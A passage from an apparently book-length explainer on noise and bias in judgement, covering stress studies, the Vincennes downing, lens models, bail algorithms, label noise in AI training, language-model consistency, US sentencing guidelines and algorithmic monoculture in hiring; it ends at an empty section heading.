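| 60% armed | Half | 87% | 48% |

Hurrying the officer with no expectation adds equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Hurrying the officer who expects a weapon adds 6 misses per 100 armed people but 29 false alarms per 100 unarmed people. As with anchoring, an expectation the whole force shares produces bias, while expectations that differ between officers produce noise.

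Relying on expectations is reasonable when they are accurate. If 60% of the people really are armed, the officer's expectation saves a little time without reducing overall accuracy. If only 10% are armed, the same officer gets about 45% of hurried decisions wrong, compared with 27% for an officer who began with no expectation.

A short deadline may make little difference to an obvious case but cut short the thinking that a difficult one needs. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* describes evidence that people take longer and choose less consistently when the options are close in value. The paper's model is best suited to choices that take a second or two, so it offers only an analogy for a diagnosis that takes ten minutes.

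### From students to professionals

Experiments that use gambles may also fail to measure the kind of judgement that stress harms most. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions (2016)*, another pooled analysis, found that stress impairs working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or ideas. Deciding whether to bet on a coin toss uses these abilities far less than medical diagnosis does, because a doctor has to keep several possible diagnoses in mind and give one up when a test result contradicts it.

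Studies of working professionals seldom isolate the effect of stress on judgement. Morosan, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Protocol Adherence in Emergency Departments*, reviewed 58 publications on how closely emergency staff follow recommended procedures. One earlier review had found adherence rates from 0% to 98%. In a study of 618 hospitals, only 19% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, received every recommended step of the three-hour treatment plan. The reported barriers included mental overload and fatigue, but also crowding, too few staff and poor knowledge of the guidelines. A step may therefore be missed because no nurse was free rather than because somebody judged badly. The review shows that care under pressure varies greatly, but not how much of the variation comes from stress.

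Experiments on students can separate these causes, but their results may not apply to professionals. The cold water used to cause stress in the laboratory is unrelated to the gamble that follows, whereas a doctor with a failing patient faces fear, a deadline and important evidence all at once. Training might protect professionals by making the necessary steps routine, so that those steps need less working memory. But professionals also face much harder decisions than students choosing between lotteries, and more depends on them, so the effect of stress could be smaller or larger than in the laboratory. Sokol-Hessner's result is good evidence against the general claim that stress makes people erratic, but weak evidence about emergency doctors.

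Physical signs of stress, such as a raised heart rate in a pilot or a surgeon, do not show whether the person's judgement has suffered. Ríos-Flórez and colleagues played recordings of a busy street at 85 to 95 decibels to 56 students while they did a card-gambling task and chose between money now and money later. These students' heart rates rose far more than those of 78 students who worked in silence, but the two groups' choices did not differ significantly.

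### Iran Air Flight 655

Investigators often blame stress for real disasters, but its role is hard to prove, as the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 shows. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* recounts that the plane was on a routine flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai along a designated commercial route.

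Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first public account, based on reports from the ship. The official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), contradicted much of it. The first three comparisons in the table come from the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, and the last comes from Snopes.

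| | First account or crew's recollection | Findings of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Flight path | Outside the normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Identification signal | Mode II, a military signal | Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use |

The ship's Aegis radar and combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly, so the crew were not misled by a faulty machine. All four errors made the aircraft look more like an attacking warplane. If stress had only added scatter, some errors would probably have made it look more harmless. But the four judgements were not independent, because the crew were talking to one another and one mistaken report could have influenced the rest.

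The crew had reason to be stressed. Time's *blaming men not machines* reports that they had been in combat for the first time that morning, in a skirmish with Iranian gunboats. According to the inquiry's timings, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the ship destroyed the aircraft seven minutes after detecting its take-off, and the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty wrote that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". Time's article, which appeared before the report's release, was more definite, saying the inquiry had concluded that stress led to the misreadings.

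The cautious wording is easier to defend because nobody measured the crew's stress, and no calmer crew faced the same situation for comparison. Time pressure and the expectation of an attack could have produced a false alarm even in a calm crew, as they did for the hurried police officer. The crew also took the aircraft's failure to answer their radio warnings as a sign of hostility, but its silence was weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed. Snopes reports that they made four calls on a military emergency frequency and three on a civilian one, but did not try the air traffic control frequencies on which an airliner was most likely to respond.

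Decisions made before the crew were under this pressure may be part of the explanation. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, Captain David Carlson describes an earlier confrontation with an Iranian warship, in which the captain of another American ship feared that the *Vincennes* would provoke the Iranians and recommended de-escalation. Headquarters agreed and ordered the *Vincennes* to back off. If the captain of the *Vincennes* was generally readier than others to confront a possible enemy, that would be a stable difference between commanders rather than an effect of stress on the day. The case also can't show how often stress leads to such mistakes, because crews who correctly hold their fire under similar pressure are rarely investigated.

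## What formulas and AI systems make consistent, and what they do not

Given the same case, a formula gives the same answer at the start and end of a night shift, with or without a deadline. Because of this consistency, a simple formula that researchers fit to an expert's past judgements usually predicts the outcomes of new cases better than the expert does, even though the researchers use no information about how the past cases turned out.

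### The lens model

Researchers build such a formula by judgement analysis, the method that grew out of Hammond's work. They use linear regression to find a weight for each cue, such as a patient's test score, so that multiplying the cues by their weights and adding the results matches the expert's judgements as closely as possible. The formula keeps the importance the expert usually gives to each cue but drops whatever made the expert treat a particular case differently. This makes the judgements better if the cause was tiredness or distraction.

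The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s and Hammond's group later turned into an equation, shows how large the improvement can be. In its simplest form,

accuracy = predictability × match × consistency

Accuracy, predictability, match and consistency are all correlations, which are 1 for a perfect relationship and 0 for none. Accuracy is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the actual outcomes. Predictability is the correlation between the predictions from the best possible set of weights and the actual outcomes. Match is the correlation between the predictions from the expert's weights and those from the best weights. Consistency is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the predictions from the expert's own weights.

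Suppose predictability is 0.7, match is 0.9 and consistency is 0.75. The expert's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.47. The formula uses the expert's weights but applies them the same way every time, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Replacing the expert's weights with the best ones would add only another 0.07.

This assumes that every departure from the formula is noise. An expert may also depart from it for a good reason, for instance because two mild symptoms are alarming together. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, therefore used the full equation, which adds a further term to the expert's accuracy:

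C × √(1 − predictability²) × √(1 − consistency²)

C is the correlation between the expert's departures from the formula and the part of the outcome that the best weights do not predict. In the example, the two square roots multiply to 0.47, so the expert would beat the formula only if C were above about 0.33.

Correlation does not measure statistical bias, however. If an underwriter's premiums are always exactly £400 too high, they still correlate perfectly with the right premiums. Fitting a formula to an expert's judgements removes noise but not bias, because regression gives the formula the same average as the judgements used to build it. A formula fitted to this underwriter's premiums would also be £400 too high.

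### Experts against formulas

The studies that Meehl reviewed in 1954 compared clinicians with formulas fitted to actual outcomes. Fitting such a formula requires records of how past cases turned out. Goldberg wanted to know whether judgements could be improved without these records. He used data Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each used the personality test scores of 861 psychiatric patients to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic.

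Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the ratings and the formula's predictions with the patients' diagnoses. The typical psychologist had an accuracy of 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was fitted to in 86% of the pairs. When he built the formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

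The gain was small partly because some of the psychologists' departures from their formulas were useful. Predictability averaged 0.46, match 0.68 and consistency 0.77, so the simple equation predicts an accuracy of 0.24. The psychologists reached 0.28, so their subtler reasoning made up for roughly half of the accuracy they lost through inconsistency.

Averaging the psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling them. The mean rating of all 29 had an accuracy of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a formula fitted to that mean. Averaging had presumably removed most of the noise already, so the formula had little left to remove and lost some of the useful subtleties in the ratings. But getting 29 opinions on every patient would be very expensive, while a formula costs almost nothing to use.

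Later reviews support Goldberg's main result. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens model studies covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. People's average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of formulas fitted to their judgements was 0.64. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) also found that such formulas did better than the people, especially when the outcome was an objective fact.

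Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* examined how much the experts' weights had contributed to this success. For each of several studies, Dawes and a colleague had generated 10,000 formulas that used the right cues and counted each in the right direction, but with weights of random size. They also tried weighting every cue equally. The table shows the average accuracy in three of the studies.

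| What the experts predicted | Experts | Formulas fitted to the experts | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades of graduate students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights or better, so the formulas fitted to experts worked mostly because they were consistent. The experts' contribution was knowing which cues mattered and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula combining the recorded features did.

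Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers got 44.4 right on average, and their formulas got 43.3. But when Goldberg rescaled some of the financial figures, which had very uneven distributions, 72% of the formulas did better than their officers. Whether formulas or experts predict better can therefore depend on how the researcher prepares the data.

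*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. A formula that is only as accurate as a clinician may still be worth using because it is cheaper.

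### The bail study

Dawes limited his claim to comparisons where the expert and the formula use the same recorded information. Judges setting bail see the defendant in person, so they may know something that isn't in the record. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on past cases to predict which defendants would miss court or offend again if released. Their simulations, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, suggested that following the algorithm could cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

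Such simulations face the selective labels problem: researchers know the outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge releases the 60 who seem calm and jails the 40 who seem agitated. Six of those released, or 10%, miss their court date. An algorithm that uses only the records will predict a 10% risk for everyone. But if half of the agitated defendants would have missed court, releasing all 100 would lead to 26 missed dates rather than the predicted 10.

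Kleinberg's team reduced this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges. If a lenient judge releases 20 more of every 100 similar defendants than a stricter judge does, researchers can learn something about the people the stricter judge would have jailed. Nobody can observe what defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have done if released, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about them. They also chose bail because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. In sentencing, a judge may jail a low-risk offender as punishment, and a simulation would wrongly count that as a failed prediction.

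The judges in the study released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as defendants with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed more people, but the additional people came from all levels of risk. A model trained to predict the judges' own decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges, which repeats Goldberg's result in real courts. The judges also made systematic errors, tending to be too lenient with high-risk defendants facing a minor charge and too harsh with low-risk defendants facing a serious one. A model of the judges would reproduce this bias, and only a model trained on outcomes could correct it.

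Later studies weaken the case for replacing judges. Rambachan used the same data with less restrictive assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made such mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing all of their decisions was better depended on how one weighed crime against detention. Angelova and colleagues found that some of the 62 judges they studied did better than an algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances.

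The tools that courts use may also be worse than the one Kleinberg's team built. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied the Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on nine factors. Its recommendations were harsher than the judges' own decisions and more often wrong. In a field trial with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score made errors at about the same rate as judges who did not. Kleinberg's simulation therefore shows what a good algorithm might achieve if courts followed it, not what risk scores have achieved so far.

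### What a model learns from human labels

An AI system that learns from examples needs a label for each one, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". The label is often a person's judgement, because the true answer is unknown or would take years to find out. Training on these labels is much like fitting a formula to an expert, but the system can learn far more complicated patterns and the labels usually come from many people. The consequence is that a model of several judges evens out their fluctuations and individual quirks but keeps any misconception they share, as Cronbach and Gleser wrote in a 1965 book that Goldberg quotes.

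The error equation shows how much this matters for the two groups of underwriters described earlier. In Leeds, bias was 4 and noise squared was 5.6. In York, bias was 1 and noise squared was 16. Suppose each office trains a model on its own premiums, and the model in effect averages 100 premiums for each kind of policy. If the random errors are independent, averaging divides noise squared by 100 and leaves the bias unchanged. The mean squared error falls from 21.6 to 16.06 in Leeds and from 17 to 1.16 in York. The two offices were almost equally accurate, but the Leeds model's mean squared error is nearly fourteen times that of the York model.

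Random errors cancel out less well when the labels are yes or no. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer and that the people labelling their mammograms pick the wrong answer at random 10% of the time. They will correctly label 9 of the 10 cancers, but also label 99 of the 990 healthy women as having cancer. A model trained on these labels will overestimate how common cancer is by a factor of more than ten. With enough images, it can still rank them correctly from least to most suspicious, because images that show cancer are labelled "cancer" more often than images that don't. Someone who knows the true rate can then correct the overall level of the model's estimates.

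A mistake that most people share does more damage than mistakes that vary from person to person. If nearly everyone labels scans with a certain kind of faint tumour as healthy, the model will learn to treat such shadows as a sign of health. It will then rank those scans wrongly, and collecting more labels from the same people will only make it more confident in the error.

The same reasoning applies to chatbots, which companies train partly on human ratings. People score or compare answers, and training adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that would score highly. If raters sometimes carelessly pick the worse of two answers, their mistakes will average out over many ratings. But if most raters are impressed by a confident tone, the chatbot will learn to sound confident even when it is wrong. Some disagreement is also a matter of taste, and averaging the ratings of people who want short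 answers with those of people who want long ones may produce a length that suits neither.

Researchers also need labels to test AI systems, and noise is harder to avoid in these labels because a test usually has one official answer per question. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system will score only 90%. For *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (2024), Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues asked several people to label the same questions, such as whether an everyday sentence is plausible. Noise in the labels changed estimates of performance by almost 10% in some cases, and by more than 4% for ChatGPT.

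### Knee X-rays labelled with AI help

Expert labels are expensive, so some projects have non-experts label medical images with help from an AI system. This could make averaging their labels less effective, because averaging removes noise but not the errors people share when they follow the same suggestion. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested whether such help makes labels more accurate. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with an AI system and once without, four weeks apart and in varying order. The system was trained on the labels in a public image collection, and the researchers chose the 50 images so that it agreed with those labels on only 70% of them.

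AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the collection's labels. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing those labels and settled their disagreements in a meeting. They put 23 of the 50 images in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without AI help and 80.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. There was also no clear benefit when the researchers kept all 50 images, whether they counted the doubtful ones as healthy or as diseased.

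Most of the original gain came from the doubtful images. Measured against the collection's labels, seeing the AI's answer improved the students' accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on those images and by 2.5 points on the rest. The students were agreeing more often with the collection's labels on X-rays that the panel could not classify.

The data do not support the suspicion that the AI had simply learned the collection's mistakes. Its grades matched the collection's on 61% of the images where the panel disagreed with the collection, compared with 82% of the remaining images. The panel's grades are also not clearly better than the originals, since its members agreed only slightly when grading independently. A firmer conclusion is that accuracy measured against human labels is agreement with the people who made them, so a different group of experts can make the same AI tool look more or less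 useful.

### Three runs of the same case

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so unlike a fixed formula they can have occasion noise. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured its effect on a medical decision in *Consistent but Biased*. They simulated a spine surgery department with seven AI agents, each a language model with a role such as neurologist or anaesthetist. They gave the department 20 published cases of patients whose spinal cord was compressed in the neck. The agent acting as chair decided whether to operate now, do more tests first or treat the patient without surgery.

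The researchers ran each case three times with the same written reports. All three rulings agreed in only 50% of cases. For one 75-year-old man, the chair decided on surgery in one run, treatment without surgery in another and more tests in the third.

Bai and colleagues then gave the chair and its deputy personas, which are instructions about how to behave. The three runs agreed in 85% of cases with an autocratic chair and in 90% with an avoidant one. But the autocratic chair ruled "operate now" in 93% of runs and the avoidant chair in 2%, compared with 57% for a chair with no persona. The rulings therefore depended heavily on the persona, even though many developers would take the agreement between runs as a sign of greater reliability.

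A chair that nearly always gives the same ruling will agree with itself whatever the case. The autocratic chair ruled for immediate surgery in 56 of its 60 runs, so if it had drawn its rulings at random in those proportions, three rulings would have matched about 81% of the time (56/60 cubed). For the avoidant chair, the figure was 86%. Both chairs agreed with themselves only about 4 percentage points more often than chance would predict, compared with 25 points for the chair with no persona. An index that corrects for chance agreement did not rise with either persona.

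In the terms of a noise audit, the personas reduced occasion noise but introduced a large difference in level. If one hospital installed the autocratic chair and another the avoidant one, each would get consistent rulings from its own system, but the two systems would give most patients different rulings. The rulings would differ mainly in timing, since surgery remained the eventual plan in at least 88% of them under every persona.

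Bai and colleagues did not grade the rulings, so nobody knows which chair was most accurate, but the 75-year-old's case shows how agreement can mislead. Scans suggested that he had both a compressed spinal cord and hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery in all three runs and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. His real doctors also operated on his neck first, but his walking kept getting worse over the following year. They then treated the hydrocephalus.

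### Small changes to the input

Developers can remove much of the run-to-run variation by making a language model always choose the most probable word. Identical inputs should then give identical outputs, but real cases are seldom described in identical words. One doctor may write a full sentence where another uses abbreviations and makes a typing error.

In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on 3,822 short passages, each about two people. The models decided whether each passage supported a stereotyped claim about one person, the other or neither. Three of the models ran with random word choice switched off. The researchers then added typing errors or informal spellings, or removed punctuation, in amounts plausible for human writers. This changed between 0.7% and 12.3% of a model's verdicts, depending on the model and the type of error.

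The typing errors were random, but they biased the verdicts in one direction. Models changed their verdict on a passage from neutral to biased far more often than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120. The most robust of the four models changed few verdicts, so the problem depends partly on which model an organisation chooses.

### Stable choices and unstable probabilities

Some AI systems return a decision and a set of probabilities instead of text. One is Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that makes fast choices for other software to act on. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 41,500 responses from Jev, many of them to classic tests of psychological bias.

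In the test for sunk costs, Jev had to decide whether to invest in an unattractive project. People are often more willing to invest in a project if they have already spent money on it, although money that is gone should not affect the decision. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses. But when money had already been spent on the project, the probability it gave to investing rose from 1% to about 6.5% in the original version of the test, and from zero to about 9% in a reworded version.

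Framing had a larger effect. Jev chose between a certain outcome and a gamble that was equally good on average. When the researchers described the outcomes in the original test as losses instead of gains, the probability Jev assigned to the gamble option rose by about 34 percentage points, but it still chose the certain outcome in 97% of responses. In a reworded version of the test, the loss framing lowered that probability by about 11 points and never changed Jev's choice.

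Checking only the final choices would have missed nearly all of this. A change in probability can still matter, because software often acts on the probability. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the probability is at least 80% and otherwise passes it to a person. A shift from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though the model's preferred answer stayed the same.

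Jev's choices could also depend on the order of the options. In one task it had to choose between a programme that eliminated a small risk and one that prevented more harm overall. It chose the one that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when that programme was listed second, but in 65.6% when it was listed first.

Jev's answers to a question about probability give the clearest warning that consistent answers can be wrong. Jev had to say whether it was more likely that a person had a certain job, or that the person had that job and also belonged to an activist group. The second cannot be more likely, because everyone who fits it also fits the first. Jev answered the well-known original version correctly in all 500 responses. It answered a reworded version incorrectly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 further versions, 54% of its responses were wrong. It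 was wrong every time on nine of those versions and right every time on eleven.

Repeating a question would therefore not have shown whether Jev's answer was correct, and neither would its stated confidence. If many organisations relied on the same model, they would all make the same mistake. To find the error, somebody had to know the right answer and ask the question in more than one way.

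## When variation between experts is worth keeping

Some variation between experts may be useful. If a shared model wrongly rejects a loan applicant, every lender that uses it will reject them. Loan officers also make mistakes, but because they disagree with one another, an applicant wrongly rejected by one can try another. Noise is only the unwanted part of the variation, and who decides what is unwanted depends on the judgement. An insurance company can decide how closely its underwriters should agree, since it bears most of the cost when they don't. For prison sentences, the legislature, the judges and the defendants may all disagree about how much variation is acceptable.

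### The fairness argument

One argument against variation between judges works even if nobody knows the right sentence. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Like cases deserve like treatment.
2. Which judge a person draws is not a feature of the case.
3. So differences in treatment that come from the draw are unjust.

Whether variation between experts is unwanted depends on what people use their judgements for, even in matters of taste. Suppose one film critic gives a film five stars and another gives it two. The choice of critic is not a feature of the film, but the variation isn't unfair, because nobody owes a film equal treatment. If the two critics were awarding public grants to film-makers, however, each applicant could fairly demand the same standard.

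Suppose two doctors recommend different drugs for the same patient because one of them remembers a bad reaction that is missing from the patient's notes. Both premises hold, and the patient is unlucky if she gets the doctor who doesn't know. But the premises don't determine how to remove the difference. If both doctors went by the notes alone, they would both give her the wrong drug, so it would be better to add the reaction to her notes.

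The hardest case is one in which two judges sentence identical robbers differently. One thinks a sentence should match the seriousness of the crime and imposes five years. The other gives more weight to rehabilitation, which the law also permits, and imposes two. A defender of the judges can dispute the premise that the two cases are alike, because which cases are alike depends on what punishment is for. One judge compares offenders by their crimes and the other by their prospects, and each may be consistent.

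This explains why neither judge has made a mistake, but it is little help to the robber with the longer sentence. Nothing about him or his crime accounts for the extra three years. The same state is punishing both men, and it has applied different standards to the same conduct.

A lottery can be fair when people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided. The philosopher John Broome argued that fairness then requires giving them equal chances of getting it, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) discusses this view in connection with jobs. But the two robbers are not competing for a single short sentence. A court doesn't need a lottery because it can give them both the same sentence.

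The argument for giving every robber the same sentence does not establish how long that sentence should be. A court could satisfy it by giving them all five years or all fifty.

### The federal sentencing guidelines

*Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) traces how the United States tried by law to stop sentences from depending on which judge heard the case. In 1973 Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, called the almost unchecked power of sentencing judges "terrifying and intolerable". A study the next year found that one judge would have sentenced a defendant to twenty years where another gave three. Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which created a commission to write guidelines. The guidelines set a range for each combination of offence and criminal record, and judges usually had to stay within it.

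Differences between judges shrank, but not dramatically. The typical gap between two judges' averages fell from 17% to 11%. Yang also cites Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback's finding that the judge's identity explained 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95.

In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the mandatory federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. The Court did not base its ruling on a view that disagreement between judges is good. In 2007, *Gall* stopped appeal courts from presuming that a sentence outside the guideline range was unreasonable, and *Kimbrough* allowed judges to depart from the guidelines when they disagreed with the policy behind them.

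*Kimbrough* also illustrates why discretion can be valuable. The guidelines had treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, a ratio that many judges thought indefensible but had to apply while the guidelines were mandatory. If the ratio was wrong, the rule had reduced noise by imposing the same bias on every court. Judges who are free to disagree with a rule can at least correct for its bias in the sentences they impose.

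In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal district judges said the new advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the earlier mandatory ones. Judges know the system well, but the survey also concerned their own power.

Meanwhile, the differences between judges grew. Yang linked sentencing records to judges in courts that assign cases at random. Before *Booker*, a judge who was one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence. After the 2007 decisions, such a judge added 5.3 months, so level noise doubled and its square roughly quadrupled. Yang does not attribute all the disparity to judges, because prosecutors also decide when to invoke mandatory minimum sentences.

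The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) later compared judges within 30 cities over 13 years. The average gap between a city's harshest and most lenient judges, measured relative to the guidelines, rose from 18.2 to 23.7 and then to 27.6 percentage points, although the growth slowed after 2011. The Commission (2020) also found that differences between districts had increased.

Tailoring sentences to offenders cannot explain the growing gap between judges' average sentences. In courts that assign cases at random, judges who responded to the same facts in the same way would have similar averages, however closely they tailored each sentence. The wider gap is therefore a drawback of discretion. Defenders of discretion say that judges need it to fit the sentence to the offender, but these studies did not measure whether it led to sentences that suited individual offenders better.

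### When everyone uses the same model

A shared model removes the differences between decision-makers. Suppose that five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of the people who would repay a loan. If their mistakes are independent, only one such person in 100,000 will be rejected by all five. If all five use the same model, one in ten will be. The total number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but with a shared model they all fall on the same people.

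Variation also helps people who should not get a loan to get one. If each of five lenders wrongly accepts 10% of applicants who will not repay, 41% of those applicants will find at least one willing lender if the lenders decide independently, compared with 10% if they share a model.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that this worry about exclusion is much weaker for jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed, a firm that rejects one candidate hires another, so sharing a model changes who ends up without work but not how many people do. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an applicant has better chances with separate models if every firm takes everyone above a fixed score. Lending is closer to this second case, so most of the worry still applies there.

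In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated rejection in 4 million real applications to 156 employers. The employers all used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games and then recommends for or against them. Its 555 models covered 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. On average, the models recommended against 42% of applications. If ten such decisions were independent and equally strict, about one person in 6,000 would fail at all ten. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed at all ten. This rate was still higher than chance would predict when Bommasani and colleagues accounted for how strict each position was.

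For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. They found that rejection by every company was about as common as chance would predict.

Pymetrics applicants' outcomes at different companies were clearly linked, but the shared vendor may not be the only reason. Real applicants differ in ability, so ten recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. The invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, which gave companies less reason to agree. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so playing badly on one afternoon could affect ten applications and turn occasion noise into a lasting disadvantage.

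When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But applicants would have needed to try 25 models to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

### Two firms and one ranking

Sharing a model can also harm the firms that use it, even if it is more accurate than their own recruiters. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms.

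Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two poor. Two recruiters each rank the excellent candidate first 70% of the time and last otherwise, and their mistakes are independent. The algorithm ranks her first 85% of the time and last otherwise. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 45.5% | 40.3% |
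| Firm uses the algorithm | 55.3% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, compared with 45.5% if both had kept their recruiters. When the algorithm overlooks her, it does so for both firms, so she goes unhired 15% of the time, compared with 9% when two recruiters judge her independently.

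The harm occurs only if the algorithm ranks her first between about 82% and 91% of the time. Above that range, both firms would gain from sharing the algorithm. Below it, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better to keep its own recruiter.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the same thing can happen under several standard models of ranking errors, but not all. Sharing an algorithm makes no difference in one model and can be an advantage in another. The losses in their examples are small. With three firms choosing among four candidates, the average value of a hire is 0.551 if all the firms use the algorithm and 0.552 if none do. In another example, the loss is about 4%.

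*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later proved a limit on the damage for any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper and the bail study.) When firms choose their advice freely, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best choice of advice would achieve. The proof assumes, roughly, that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a source is systematically biased against some candidates, the guarantee weakens and can fail. Losing half the value would still be a disaster, so the proof rules out only the very worst outcomes. The pymetrics data cannot show how large the loss is in practice, because they record who was recommended and not how well the people hired did their jobs.

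### Noisy advice and biased advice

Noise might also protect people from a biased adviser. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, simulated four officers who wander among 1,000 residents and decide whether to detain the people they meet. An officer begins with a belief z, between 0 and 1, that a resident is guilty. Advice then changes it:

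new belief = z^β + ε

The officer detains the resident if the new belief is at least 0.5. Advice leans towards detention when β is below 1 and against it when β is above 1. The random shock ε is always zero for an algorithm but can be anything from -0.5 to 0.5 for the noisiest human adviser.

Strongly biased advice had less effect on the number of detentions when it was noisy. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied therefore recommend human advice when nobody can test an algorithm well enough.

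This result follows almost directly from the formula. Suppose that officers' starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the first set of simulations, and that β is 0.25. Without noise, officers detain everyone for whom z is at least 0.5⁴, or 94% of the people they meet. If there are random shocks, and all values between -0.5 and 0.5 are equally likely, the probability of detention is z^β, which averages 1/(1 + β), or 80%. With neutral advice, officers detain 50% with or without noise. Random shocks move the chance of detention in each case closer to 50%, so they pull any lopsided overall rate towards 50% too.

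Noise can soften the effect of a biased algorithm and still lead to more mistakes. In the simulation, 90% of the residents are guilty, and an officer's starting belief has nothing to do with whether a resident is one of them, so advice that leads to more detentions is right more often. When β is 0.25, noise therefore reduces the share of correct decisions from 85% to 74%. If only 10% of the residents were guilty, noise would raise it from 15% to 26%. A police chief who suspected that an algorithm was biased could also soften the effect by telling officers to give its advice less weight, without making detention depend on chance.

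Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied also question whether noise audits are feasible, because noisier advice did not make the total number of detentions vary more between runs. But random errors largely cancel in a total, and a noise audit compares judgements of the same case, where the errors don't cancel. A stable total also doesn't help a resident whom an officer detains because of a random error.

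### What inconsistent recruiters can teach an algorithm

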